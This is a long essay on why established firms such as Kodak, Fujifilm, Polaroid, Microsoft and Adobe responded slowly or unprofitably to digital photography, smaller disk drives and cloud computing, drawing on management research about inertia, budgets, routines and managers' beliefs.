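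Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development between 1966 and 2006, more than 5 percent of its revenue. This total includes research on film, copiers and medicines, so it is a poor measure of Kodak's digital effort. The one-third share is more informative, but it covers only research and not what Kodak spent on turning inventions into products.

Kodak at first relied on consumer products that combined film with digital technology. Customers who used its Photo CD, introduced in 1992, still took their pictures on film. A photo processor then scanned the film onto a disc so that customers could view the pictures on a television.

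| | Expensive digital camera | Cheap digital camera | Photo CD | Film camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of equipment | $10,000 | $900 | $350–500 (disc player) | Under $50 |
| Resolution (millions of pixels) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 18 | 2–20 |
| Storage | Included with camera | $3 for up to 50 images | $20 for up to 100 images | Under $10 for 24 images |

Few consumers wanted the Photo CD, although it looks like an excellent compromise on these figures. Its images had 16 times the resolution of an ordinary television, so most of the detail was invisible unless the viewer zoomed in or made a print. Vinokurova and Kapoor argue that the Photo CD would have suited real estate agents, professional photographers and other businesses that handled many images. Kodak marketed it to consumers because the consumer division was its largest and had the most money to spend on a launch.

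Other hybrids had mixed results. Kodak, Fuji, Canon, Nikon and Minolta developed the Advanced Photo System of 1996, a film format with some digital features. The partners expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997 but sold less than half that many. Cineon let film studios edit digitally while still shooting on film, which helped keep Kodak's factories busy. Only the imaging kiosk, a machine in shops where customers could edit and print their pictures, made a profit.

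The hybrids are ambiguous evidence about Kodak's motives. Kodak hoped the Photo CD would lead consumers to reject the poorer images from rivals' electronic cameras, which would have kept film in use longer. But Kodak was also selling the best digital images an ordinary household could afford. The hybrids probably didn't delay Kodak much, because consumers could not buy a cheap digital camera that matched film until the late 1990s at the earliest.

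### Copiers, medicines and the return to photography

Kodak also tried to become less dependent on photography. It entered the copier business in 1975 with a machine that impressed even Xerox, and by 1978 it had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers. Xerox responded by overhauling how it developed and made copiers, and IBM entered the market in 1982. By 1984 Kodak's share had fallen below 20 percent.

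In 1988 Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, mostly with borrowed money. It hoped to find medicines among the 500,000 chemical compounds it had collected through its research on film. By 1991 copiers and pharmaceuticals brought in more than two-fifths of Kodak's sales. But the copiers earned almost nothing, and the cost of the debt made it hard to pay for drug research.

The board dismissed the chief executive in 1993 and hired George Fisher from the electronics company Motorola. Fisher concluded that film was the only business producing much cash, and that it could not support all the others. Between 1993 and 1996 Kodak spun off its chemical subsidiary and sold Sterling and most of the copier business. Although the Sterling purchase was a disappointment, its parts sold for about $6.2 billion, more than the $5.1 billion Kodak had paid. The gain was roughly 3 percent a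 year, before counting Sterling's profits, its research costs and the interest on the debt.

Fisher concentrated on photography and created a separate digital division. In 1994 Apple began selling the QuickTake 100, a consumer camera that Kodak had designed and made. According to the 2025 article, it sold 80,000 units in its first year, eight times as many digital cameras as all companies combined had sold before then. The draft had put the number at 40,000 and called it a disappointment to Apple.

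Kodak's most expensive error about timing in the 1990s was to expect the change to digital too soon. Fisher expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. He later explained that Kodak had expected digital photography to come fast, and had to find an interim strategy when it did not. The market for digital cameras was tiny, with worldwide sales not passing one million until 1999, and film was still thriving. Kodak's profits peaked at $2.5 billion in 1999, according to a figure from The Economist quoted by Braverman (2012) in *Kodak on its deathbed*.

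### A market leader that lost money

Consumers began switching to digital cameras in large numbers at the start of the 2000s, and Kodak had good ones ready. Its digital business broke even in 2003. Kodak led the American market for the next two years, with a share of 21.3 percent in 2005, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018).

Kodak's digital business could not replace the profits of its film business. In 2000 Kodak's photography division had operating income of $1.4 billion on sales of $10.2 billion. In 2011 film earned $34 million, and digital cameras lost $349 million. PetaPixel reports that Kodak's share of the digital camera market fell from 27 percent in 1999 to 7 percent in 2010, as Canon, Nikon and others overtook it.

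Kodak then looked for another product that customers would need to buy repeatedly, as they had once bought film. In 2005 it appointed Antonio Perez, who had worked at the printer company Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a line of inkjet printers. The printers cost about $50 more than competing models, but their ink was half the price, which would appeal to people who printed many photographs. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year. Smartphones soon made a separate camera unnecessary for most people and let them show and share pictures without printing them. Kodak ran short of cash while paying for both the printer business and the closure of its film factories.

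### Rigidity, high expectations or a bad business

Many accounts blame inertia, the tendency of an organization to keep doing what made it successful. Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, attribute Kodak's slow response to its middle managers, culture and rigid bureaucracy. They use the idea of "core rigidities", skills and habits that once gave a firm its advantage and later prevent it from changing. In their view, Kodak's middle managers never learned to think digitally, even though the company kept changing its chief executive.

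Kodak nonetheless led the American market for digital cameras, possibly because it bypassed the managers Lucas and Goh describe. Its separate digital division had its own staff and budget, and hired people from Apple, IBM and Silicon Graphics. Shih argues that the division was free of the old business, but he also recalls that veteran film managers felt entitled to jobs in the new businesses or wanted to control the sales of digital products. In 2003 Kodak merged the consumer digital division with the film and professional divisions. Lucas and Goh may therefore be right about the managers even if the managers did not determine the outcome.

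The best testimony of inertia at Kodak concerns the years before Shih arrived. Stephen Waybright, a Kodak engineer from 1983 to 1997, disagreed with Shih in a comment under Shih's article. In 1990 Waybright was chief engineer of a digital system that made fantasy photographs at the Epcot theme park and could deliver prints across most of the United States the next day. He wrote that by 1993 the engineers could see how to turn it into an online service for sharing and printing pictures, but that Kodak wanted digital growth "only where it was not potentially parasitic to film."

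An online photo service would have had few customers in 1993. But by Waybright's account, a couple of programmers could have built the first version, and Kodak would have learned how people used digital pictures years before it committed to printers. Rejecting such a cheap trial because it might hurt film sales deserves to be called an underreaction. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one engineer's memory, more than twenty years later, of a project he favored.

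Vinokurova and Kapoor think inertia explains little. In their fuller draft they identified 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007 and found that Kodak had done most of what researchers recommend: it invested early, set up separate units, bought other companies and hired outsiders to run the firm. They instead blame a combination of high expectations and uncertainty. Kodak judged each new business against film, which was extraordinarily profitable, and nobody knew when customers would switch. The illusion of resilience made new businesses look even worse by comparison, because film kept growing while digital photography was held back by the batteries, printers and home computers of the time. Kodak therefore gave up on one alternative after another before it could know which would succeed.

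Their method probably makes Kodak look more active than it was. They took most of the 24 decisions from letters to shareholders, where companies advertise what they have done and seldom mention a decision not to launch something, such as Waybright's photo service. The people they interviewed also had reason to defend their own record. The researchers became more cautious between the draft, which calls inertia an "inaccurate" explanation of Kodak's failure, and the published article, which accepts that inertia probably influenced some decisions and denies only that it was the sole cause.

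Their explanation also overlaps with the one they reject, because judging a new business by film's current profits is itself a mistake about cannibalization. High expectations may have led Kodak to abandon other businesses too early. Its health division, which included Sterling, brought in about a quarter of both revenue and earnings in 1991. But lower expectations would not have made digital cameras profitable.

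Shih blames Kodak's failure on the economics of digital cameras. A film manufacturer needed a century of specialized experience, but a good engineer could build a digital camera from purchased parts. Shih calls such a technology modular. The general semiconductor industry sold the parts to anyone, so new competitors could enter easily and prices fell. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms were offering over 250 models. Sony lost its lead in televisions the same way, once other firms could assemble a set from standard components.

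Meanwhile, film became harder to make profitably as sales declined. Kodak's factories made film in huge batches, and Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type fell below a single batch. Kodak could not stockpile film because it expires. Discontinuing a type of film pushed its users toward digital cameras and left fewer products to cover the factory's costs.

Shih has a stake in his account, since it blames forces outside the division he ran. But Vinokurova and Kapoor, who did not work at Kodak, also found that firms could license the main components and hire contract manufacturers to build the cameras. Modularity is the best explanation of why Kodak's lead in 2005 was worth so little. It doesn't explain why Kodak lost market share to rivals who faced the same low barriers, or why it made the decisions it did in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone was buying digital cameras.

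### What Fujifilm did differently

Fujifilm was Kodak's closest competitor and faced the same collapse in demand. When Kodak went bankrupt in January 2012, Fujifilm's market value was about $12.6 billion and Kodak's was $220 million. Until about 2000 the two companies had behaved similarly in several respects. They spent a similar share of their sales on research and development, sold digital cameras, and were partners in the Advanced Photo System.

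Kodak and Fujifilm differed mainly in what they sold besides film. In the financial year 2001, Fujifilm had sales of 1,440 billion yen, of which 54 percent came from its imaging business (film, digital cameras and photo printing) and about 12 percent from medical systems. These figures come from a Fujifilm-sponsored report on AuntMinnie, a medical imaging news site. Demand for film peaked that year and then fell by 20 to 30 percent annually. A decline of 25 percent a year leaves less than a quarter of the market after five years.

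In 2004 Fujifilm adopted a restructuring plan called VISION75. The Shashi's *Restructuring for the death of the core business*, a company history, reports that Fujifilm cut about 5,000 jobs and used its film technology to make materials for liquid-crystal displays, among other products. It also expanded in healthcare and office documents. Fujifilm's *Transforming the world* reports that by about 2024 healthcare made up one-third of annual revenue of 2.96 trillion yen, or nearly a trillion yen. Medical systems brought in about 170 billion yen in 2001, although the two categories may not match. Some of the newer businesses have had difficulties. In 2026 Print Business' *Fujifilm contemplates spin off of print interests* reported a quarterly operating loss of 1.4 billion yen in the division that sells office and printing equipment.

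Ho and Chen (2018), in *Managing the Disruptive and Sustaining the Disrupted*, compare Kodak and Fujifilm and conclude that a disruptive technology need not make all of an incumbent's technical skills obsolete. For example, digital cameras made film obsolete, but Fujifilm's ability to coat a thin sheet with precise layers of chemicals was still valuable for making display materials.

However, Kodak had the same idea sixteen years before VISION75, when it bought Sterling to use its own film chemistry in medicine. In 1991 copiers and pharmaceuticals alone made up over 40 percent of Kodak's sales, so it was about as diversified as Fujifilm would be ten years later. Kodak sold these businesses while the film market was still growing, whereas Fujifilm expanded its own after the market had begun to collapse. Kodak's chemical subsidiary, Eastman Chemical, did well as an independent company.

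Comparing the two companies cannot establish why Kodak failed and Fujifilm survived. They also differed in size, debt, investors and country, and much of the evidence about Fujifilm comes from Fujifilm itself. The businesses Kodak gave up may have been worse than Fujifilm's, in which case keeping them would not have helped. The comparison does show that a film company could survive, and it suggests that underinvestment in digital cameras was not Kodak's problem, since Fujifilm survived mainly by selling other products.

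### Where Kodak went wrong

Until the early 1980s, Kodak had a forecast and was justified in waiting. Its managers had mixed motives for leaving the 1975 camera in the laboratory, but a company that tried to sell such a camera then would have lost money.

Kodak acted on its forecast from the early 1980s to 1993. One securities analyst estimated in 1992 that its work on electronic photography was losing $200 million to $400 million a year. Analysts were sceptical of such spending, and the size of the losses makes it hard to argue that Kodak should have spent more. If Waybright is right, Kodak also failed to act on a forecast it believed, but only for services that might have competed with film. That underreaction would probably have been too small to cause the bankruptcy.

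The sale of the other businesses between 1993 and 1996 was a more serious decision, because it made Kodak more dependent on photography when the company knew that film would decline. This made sense only if digital photography was going to be profitable. Kodak correctly predicted that digital cameras would replace film but misjudged who would make money from them. Kodak's debt left Fisher little choice about some of the sales, and in the mid-1990s nobody could have been sure how low the profits from digital photography would be.

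Between 2000 and 2005 Kodak responded on a large scale and made products that people liked, but it failed because the business was poor. After 2005 it also failed to forecast what digital photography would do to printing. Shih admits that Kodak's management did not fully recognize this effect, and the inkjet plan depended on people continuing to print their pictures. Other companies, including Polaroid, made the same mistake. Kodak could hardly have planned for the iPhone, which appeared in the year the printers went on sale, but it could have noticed earlier that people with digital cameras were keeping many of their pictures on a screen.

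There may have been no strategy for running Kodak that would have preserved most of its value. In 1996 investors valued the company at more than $26 billion, and its shareholders would have done far better if someone had bought it at that price. Fisher and his chief financial officer looked for a buyer in the mid-1990s and held talks with companies including Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but none bought it.

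## Routines, budgets and the move to cloud computing

A chief executive can believe a forecast and still find years later that the company has barely acted on it. In most large firms, new projects start several levels below the top. Engineers propose them, middle managers decide which to support, and senior managers choose among those. Joseph Bower, a Harvard professor who had studied this process, examined it in the disk drive industry in a 1996 article with Christensen. They found that projects for a firm's most powerful customers win support, while projects that have no customers yet run short of support and money.

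### How a budget turns down a project

For *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) collected the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that incumbents had kept up very well with technical change, so its pace, which he had suspected first, did not explain why they lost their lead. IBM, Control Data and three other pioneers of thin-film disks each worked on them for more than eight years and spent more than $50 million. Incumbents lost their lead when smaller drives arrived, which were simpler to design and often used parts that anyone could buy.

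Prices and specifications from 1981 show why incumbents neglected 5.25-inch drives. A typical 8-inch drive, the standard size in minicomputers, held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte. A 5.25-inch drive held only 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte and took five times as long to find data, so minicomputer manufacturers had no use for it. But it suited the makers of the first desktop computers because it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000.

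AcaWiki's summary of the 1996 article *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* describes how established disk-drive makers usually responded to smaller drives. An incumbent's engineers often built one of the first prototypes. The firm showed it to existing customers, who weren't interested, and put its money into better versions of the old drive. Frustrated employees left to found companies that sold the small drive to new kinds of buyers. The incumbent returned to its own prototype only after the small drive had improved enough to begin satisfying the incumbent's customers too.

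Profit margins can have the same effect as customers. Suppose an incumbent's general overhead, such as its sales force and head office, costs 30 percent of sales. A proposed product would bring in 20 million a year and leave 5 million after production costs. The accountants charge it 30 percent of sales for overhead, or 6 million, so it shows a loss of 1 million. The incumbent could reject it for that reason even if nobody doubted the technology or feared for the old product. A new company with overhead of 15 percent would earn 2 million from the same product. The incumbent would be wrong to reject the product if it added only 2 million to overhead, because the company would then gain 3 million, but right to reject it if the product needed the full sales force and head office.

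Christensen and Bower's explanation differs from cannibalization, which Igami found could account for more than half of the lag in adopting 3.5-inch drives. Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, both of which went into desktop computers. Christensen and Bower's explanation fits the earlier change from 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives better, because the first 5.25-inch drives went to buyers whom the makers of 8-inch drives did not serve, so those makers had few existing sales to protect at first.

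Christensen's figures are also a reason not to judge the incumbents too harshly. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been bought by 1995. But 129 more firms entered during those years, and 109 of them also failed. A manager who turned down a small drive in 1981 was staying out of a business in which most newcomers would fail.

### What happens after the money arrives

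Other researchers have found some incumbents spending freely on disruptive innovations. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the management scholar Clark Gilbert (not the economist Gilbert who studied preemptive patents) with explaining it. In a 2005 article, Clark Gilbert compared how eight newspaper organizations responded to the internet. He divided inertia into resource rigidity, a failure to put money and people into the new technology, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how the firm uses them.

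Gilbert found that a sense of threat made newspapers more willing to spend on the internet but made their routines more rigid. Managers who saw the internet as a danger to their advertising paid for websites that their readers and advertisers had not requested. But they also centralized decisions, experimented less and fell back on what they knew, so their websites typically copied the printed paper. One newspaper that kept its lead in its local market had, unlike its competitors, run its online business as a separate venture from the start.

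The theory is appealing because it explains how a company can spend heavily and change little. But König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate it with book retailers and telephone companies and found cases it could not explain. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's study and records the outcome as mixed.

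König and colleagues replaced the single scale from threat to opportunity with two questions: whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and how much control they think they have. Managers who expected a loss committed money only when they felt moderately in control. Perhaps managers who feel no control see no point in spending, and those who feel completely in control see no hurry. Managers who expected a gain could also commit money if they considered the change important and felt strongly in control of it. Gilbert had thought that a sense of threat was necessary, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the replication by the business school ESCP.

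The revised theory is more plausible, but König and colleagues derived it from the same German booksellers and European telephone companies that it explains. A theory with two dimensions fits a few cases more easily than a theory with one, and nobody will know how good the revised theory is until someone tests it on other industries.

It is also unclear how much newspapers would have gained from better routines. *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities* (Cozzolino and Verona, 2022) followed six Italian newspapers from 1995 to 2019 and found that those that tried out ideas with customers were more likely to revise their views of what readers valued. This supports Gilbert's view that firms are worse off when they stop experimenting. But a newspaper could learn what its readers valued and still earn too little from online advertising to replace its lost print revenue. In the United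 States in 2011, newspapers lost about ten dollars of print revenue for every dollar they gained online, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in the paper.

Routines can also become rigid when a firm feels no threat. Many companies in the 1990s adopted ISO 9000, an international standard under which a firm documents its procedures and outside auditors certify that it follows them. Mary Benner's *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009) tracks photography firms through a decade of the change from film to digital. It reports that the more a firm used such practices, the less it responded to new generations of digital technology, and that the effect was stronger for incumbents than for firms from other industries.

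This is probably because a company can document and refine only the processes it already has. A film manufacturer can compare this year's coating defects with last year's and reward improvement, but it has no such record for a camera it has never made. Benner's evidence has two weaknesses. Firms chose whether to adopt the standard, and she notes that managers may turn to process management because technological change makes them uncertain, so a struggling film company might have sought certification and launched few digital products for the same reason. She also measured product launches rather than profits, and Kodak launched many digital products that lost money.

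### Why a new bonus scheme does not fix it

An economist might expect the firm to solve the problem by paying people to work differently. Kaplan and Henderson use a small model to show why this is hard. Employees can put in two kinds of effort, a₁ and a₂, and the value of their work to the firm is

P = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂

where p₁ and p₂ are what an hour of each kind of effort is worth. The work also has a value to the employees themselves, Q, which includes their reputation with other employers and their enjoyment of it. The firm cannot observe effort directly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on P.

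Standard models assume that everyone knows what an hour of work on each product is worth. If an hour spent improving the old product used to be worth 10 and an hour on the new one 2, and a technological change reverses these values, the models predict that the firm will announce a new bonus and employees will change what they do. But managers who cannot yet recognize good work in the new business don't know the new values, so they keep rewarding work according to the old ones. A firm's routines therefore teach employees which work is worth doing as well as how to do it.

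Routines also help prevent conflict. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described them as a truce between members of an organization, each of whom has accepted a certain share of the work, pay and influence. A manager who changes how the work is done may reopen disputes over all three. In *Inertia and Incentives*, the published version of their paper, Kaplan and Henderson fault economists for having no explanation of why pay schemes are so hard to change. Their own explanation remains a theory, but it fits Gilbert's newspapers, which had money to invest in the internet but kept to their newspaper routines.

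### Microsoft's forecast

Cloud computing is a test case from an industry that saw the change coming. Companies used to buy a license for each program and run it on their own machines. With cloud computing, they rent programs, storage or computing power from a provider's data centers over the internet. Salesforce was selling business software this way by 2000, and in 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power to anyone with a credit card.

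In October 2005, before Amazon launched its cloud services, Microsoft's chief technical officer Ray Ozzie sent the company's executives a memo titled *The Internet Services Disruption* (Ozzie, 2005). He observed that businesses were considering renting software by subscription to save on infrastructure, and warned that "our business as we know it is at risk" if Microsoft did not respond. He proposed that Microsoft build a platform of internet services, for its own use and for outside developers, on a scale "never yet seen on the internet".

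Ozzie had support that many forecasters lack. In a covering note published as *Transcript*, Gates (2005) predicted that Microsoft would come to consider Ozzie's memo as critical as "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Gates wrote in 1995. Internet News' *Leaky Strategy* reports that Gates also expected large internet services to dramatically change the cost of technology for businesses.

Ozzie's forecast was right about the direction but less accurate about who would make money and how. He thought software paid for by advertising was the most challenging and promising development, but Microsoft's cloud business eventually came from charging companies for computing power and software. He wrote at length about Google, Yahoo and Apple, but the main competitor to that business was Amazon.

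Ozzie also anticipated the trouble with routines. Microsoft had separate email systems for companies (Exchange) and the internet (Hotmail), with different designs and teams. It had similar pairs for messaging and for checking users' identities. He estimated that in many areas Microsoft had already built 80 percent of what it needed. The rest required product groups to work together. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, described getting them to do so as Ozzie's broader mission and warned that it would not be easy.

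Microsoft announced its cloud platform, Windows Azure, in 2008. In his farewell memo, *Dawn of a New Day*, Ozzie (2010) recalled that it had begun with "little more than a memo, a few decks and discussions". Christensen and Bower's theory predicts that such a project would fail early, since few of Microsoft's customers were asking for it. Azure probably survived because Ozzie and Gates outranked the middle managers whose support it would normally have needed.

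### Five software and hardware companies

Management researchers have studied cloud computing much less closely than disk drives or photography, and have produced no counterpart to Igami's model or to the 27 interviews about Kodak. The companies' annual reports show what they earned, but most of what the public knows about why they acted as they did comes from journalists and the companies' executives. The comparison below is therefore good evidence about dates and revenue, but poor evidence about causes.

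| Company | Entry | Change from licenses to subscriptions | Revenue during the change | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure on sale in 2010, Office 365 in 2011 | Gradual, with both on sale | Rose every year from 2010 to 2015 | Second to Amazon in rented computing; Azure earned over $75 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Adobe | Creative Cloud in 2012 | Abrupt, with no new licensed versions after 2013 | Fell 8 percent in fiscal 2013 | Passed its old revenue in 2015; $21.5 billion in 2024 |
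| Oracle | Public cloud announced in 2011, rebuilt in 2016 | Gradual | New license sales fell from $9.4 billion in fiscal 2014 to $7.3 billion in 2016 | Small in rented computing until demand from AI companies |
| IBM | Bought the cloud provider SoftLayer in 2013 | Less important, because it already earned much from service contracts | Fell from $107 billion in 2011 to $79 billion in 2017 | Far behind Amazon and Microsoft |
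| HP | Public cloud opened in 2012 | Less important, because it sold mainly hardware | No clear effect | Closed its public cloud in January 2016 |

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had the simplest technical task. Its programs still ran on customers' own computers, and the main change was how people paid. The difficulty was financial. Suppose a program costs 900 and each of three customers buys a new version every three years, with one buying each year. The seller earns 900 a year. It then switches to a subscription of 360 a year, which each customer starts when their next purchase is due. Revenue falls to 360 in the first year, then rises to 720 in the second and 1,080 in the third. By the end of the second year, the seller has earned 720 less than it would have from licenses. It then earns 180 a year more than before, so it makes up the shortfall only at the end of the sixth year.

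Adobe's revenue followed this pattern on a smaller scale, falling from $4.4 billion in fiscal 2012 to $4.06 billion in fiscal 2013, then rising to $4.8 billion by fiscal 2015. Profit fell by almost two-thirds in fiscal 2013, yet Adobe's share price more than doubled between the end of 2011 and the end of 2013. Adobe had explained in advance why revenue would fall and gave investors subscriber numbers to watch instead. This is a counterexample to the idea that the stock market forces incumbents to protect their old products. However, designers had few good substitutes for Photoshop, so Adobe could impose a change that many of them disliked. Software firms that switch from charging per user to charging for the work of AI agents may face a similar dip in revenue when their customers have better substitutes.

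Oracle is the clearest late response among the five. Its founder, Larry Ellison, had invested his own money in Salesforce and NetSuite, another online software company, in the late 1990s, so he can hardly have overlooked the idea. Yet in 2008 he ridiculed "cloud computing" as a new name for what the industry already did. Oracle had time to respond because its databases were difficult for customers to replace. In 2016, ten years after Amazon's launch, it started again with a new data center design. In September 2025 it reported $455 billion in contracts for future revenue, much of it for AI computing, which Oracle could not have counted on in 2008 to make up for its delay.

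IBM and HP sold and maintained the computers that cloud computing made it unnecessary to own. Cloud computing caused only part of the fall in IBM's revenue, since IBM also sold several businesses in those years and a strong dollar reduced the value of its foreign sales. In 2019 IBM paid $34 billion for the software company Red Hat, largely to help clients use several providers' clouds together. HP committed $1 billion to its cloud plans in 2014 and announced the following year that it would close its public cloud. By then Amazon had cut its cloud prices dozens of times. HP responded late and failed, but it was probably sensible to leave, for the same reason that it was sensible for a disk-drive manufacturer not to enter a crowded market in 1990.

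### Microsoft in phones and in the cloud

Microsoft's failure in phones makes its success in the cloud more informative, because much about the company was the same in both cases. It foresaw both changes. In 2005 Ozzie wrote that Microsoft had long understood mobile messaging, had invested significantly in software for phones and was only then overtaking the BlackBerry. Five years later he conceded that competitors' "execution has surpassed our own in mobile experiences", despite Microsoft's "early and clear vision".

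Microsoft was about equally late to smartphones and to cloud computing, so its delay cannot explain why its cloud service succeeded and its phone software failed. Windows Phone, its answer to the iPhone, went on sale in the autumn of 2010, a little over three years after Apple's product. Azure, its cloud service, went on sale in February 2010, three and a half years after Amazon first rented out computing power. Windows Phone never won more than a few percent of the world market. In 2014 Microsoft bought the phone business of Nokia, its main partner, and the next year it wrote off $7.6 billion of the cost.

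Cannibalization also cannot explain why Microsoft did better in cloud computing than in phones. Azure competed directly with Windows Server, the licensed software that companies ran on their own machines, whereas a phone replaced little that Microsoft sold in 2007. If the wish to protect old profits had been what held Microsoft back, it should have done better in phones.

The largest difference was in complementary assets. Azure's potential customers already bought server software, databases and email from Microsoft, often under multi-year contracts. Their technical staff knew Microsoft's tools, and Microsoft's sales force knew the customers. A company could also move some of its work to Azure and keep the rest on its own Windows machines, which Amazon could not offer as easily. These assets were worth little in phones, where consumers chose their own devices and wanted the apps that outside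 developers were writing for Apple and Google. Rothaermel and Hill would have predicted both results. Cozzolino and Verona cite a similar case from typesetting, where incumbents survived changes that made their technical knowledge obsolete as long as their complementary assets kept their value, and struggled when they did not.

Customers also moved at different speeds. People replaced their phones every two years or so, while companies took a decade or more to move their computing to the cloud. The slower pace gave Microsoft time to fix a serious mistake in Azure, whose first version mostly ran programs written specially for it, although customers wanted to move the programs they already had. Microsoft fixed this fully only in 2013. In phones, each new app for the iPhone or for Android, Google's phone software, made Microsoft's product less attractive. Microsoft started again there too, with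 software that could not run the apps written for its earlier phones, and with each restart it lost users and developers it could not win back.

Finally, Google gave Android to phone manufacturers for free because it earned money from advertising, while Microsoft charged them a license fee until 2014. In the cloud, Amazon charged for computing power, so Microsoft could match Amazon's prices and still expect a profit. Two cases within one company cannot show how much each of these differences mattered, but they make it hard to blame Microsoft's culture or managers for its failure in phones without also crediting them with its success in the cloud.

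### Should the new business be a separate unit?

Christensen's remedy for the budget problem was to put the new technology into a separate unit with its own customers and costs. In the earlier example, a unit with its own overhead of 2 million would report a profit of 3 million on the product that headquarters rejected. An order too small to interest the parent company can also matter a great deal to a unit with twenty employees.

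The evidence for separate units comes mostly from case studies. Besides Gilbert's newspaper, Christensen and colleagues point to semiconductors, computers and disk drives, where some leading firms held their positions by setting up autonomous units. König and colleagues suggest that separation can help because people in a separate unit develop their own identity, which makes them see the change as a gain they can control. These cases don't show how often separate units succeed, because researchers who start with successful incumbents miss the units that failed. Kodak's separate digital division won the American market but earned little from it.

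Separation also has a drawback, as Kaplan and Henderson's model shows. Suppose a team's work would be worth 100 if the team left to start its own company. If the work is worth only 80 inside the incumbent, no pay scheme can keep the team, and the incumbent would do better to let it go and perhaps keep some shares. If the work is worth 150 inside, the extra 50 must come from something the incumbent owns, such as its sales force or technical knowledge. But if the team is too isolated to use these assets, its work is worth only 100 again. Incumbents with the greatest advantage over an entrant therefore lose the most from separation.

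Newspapers faced a difficult choice about whether to separate their online operations from print. Their presses and delivery trucks were useless online, which favored separation, but their journalists' knowledge was as useful as ever. Cozzolino and Verona found that newspapers combined the new technology with their journalism sooner when managers believed that each would strengthen the other. The successful newspaper that Gilbert studied initially kept the two apart.

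Microsoft did both, first developing Azure in Ozzie's group, outside the division that sold Windows Server, and then moving its developers into that division in December 2009, two months before Azure went on sale. Azure had its own engineers and budget while it had no customers, and gained access to Microsoft's corporate customers once it had something to sell them. This order makes sense under both theories, since a project is most vulnerable in the budget process when it has no customers, and can't use the sales force until it has a product. It might not work elsewhere. The server division's managers could have underfunded Azure to protect their license sales, and it helped that Satya Nadella, who took charge of the division in 2011 and became chief executive in 2014, wanted the cloud business to grow.

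## Managers' beliefs: Polaroid and the digital camera

A company can foresee a new technology, pay for years of research and build a good product, and still be slow to sell it because its managers are wrong about which part of the business will make money. The best-known example is Polaroid, the American company that introduced instant photography in 1948. It began digital research in 1981 and had a prototype consumer digital camera by 1993, but did not sell a digital camera until 1996. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) traces Polaroid's difficulties to its managers' beliefs about the business, above all that photography companies earn their profits from film.

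Managers with such a belief have forecast the technology correctly, and their incentives may also be sound. A manager who blocks a project to protect a bonus may know that the company would gain from it, whereas a manager with a mistaken belief expects the company to lose and would block the project even as its sole owner. A better technical forecast or a bonus in shares would not change that manager's mind.

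### Where Polaroid's profits came from

According to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid*, which draw on Tripsas and Gavetti's research, Polaroid's sales grew by 23 percent a year and its profits by 17 percent from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. The company sold cameras at or below cost to create demand for its film, much as razor companies do with razors and blades.

Polaroid's managers also believed that a technical breakthrough creates its own market, so they saw little need for market research. They spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972. In a Cambridge Judge Business School podcast (2008), Kamal Munir says Polaroid's decline began with that project, because it turned a company that designed products into one that also manufactured them. Owning film factories probably gave managers another reason to prefer products that used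 film.

Polaroid's film was so profitable partly because nobody else could sell it. The company had instant photography to itself until Kodak entered in 1976. Polaroid then won a patent case that forced Kodak out in the mid-1980s, and Kodak paid $925 million in damages in 1991.

But patents could not stop customers from switching to ordinary film. *Epilogue*, a chapter on the patent case and its aftermath, reports that the number of local "minilabs", which developed ordinary film quickly, grew from 1,000 to 14,000 in the 1980s. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Takeover Rumors Fly* said Polaroid sold roughly 7.3 million instant cameras a year in the early 1980s, but later only 3.5 million. Polaroid's instant-camera business was therefore shrinking well before consumers could buy a digital camera.

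### The prototype and the delay

Polaroid anticipated digital photography well before it went bankrupt in October 2001. News reports blamed the bankruptcy on a failure to do so, according to *The Polaroid Promise*, a history paper based on archives and interviews with former employees. The company had set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Davies reports that digital imaging took more than 40 percent of research spending by 1989 and 66 percent by 1996.

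The forecast was also public. Fortune's *The New Look of Photography* (1991) predicted that electronic photography would replace film and darkrooms in the 1990s, which turned out to be too early. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* (1993), Polaroid executives said they had spent more than $100 million over five years on new products and markets. A spokesman expected photography to shrink from 95 percent of the business to little more than half within a decade.

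In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes Polaroid's early work on digital cameras. In the mid-1980s the company's digital group tried to build an electronic version of the classic Polaroid camera that would take a picture and print it on the spot, but neither the sensors nor the printers of the time were good enough for a consumer product. The group then turned to a digital camera without a printer, and by 1993 had a working model that recorded more than a million pixels. Gavetti calls it arguably the first such camera developed for consumers.

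Senior managers objected to a digital camera without a printer because such a camera used no film. routes2market's blog post *Poloroid Redux* (2009) quotes a member of the digital group who had come from outside the company and remembered five years of constant arguments. This person said senior managers "used to turn their noses up at 38 percent margins" because film earned 70 percent.

Polaroid launched the camera, the PDC-2000, in 1996 at a price of roughly $3,000 to $5,000. According to a launch report by epi-centre, it weighed two pounds and took pictures of up to 1,600 by 1,200 pixels with a sensor Polaroid had designed itself. Polaroid probably lost few sales to the three-year delay, since the market for digital cameras was still tiny. The bigger problem was that it spent those years without learning to sell a digital product to ordinary people.

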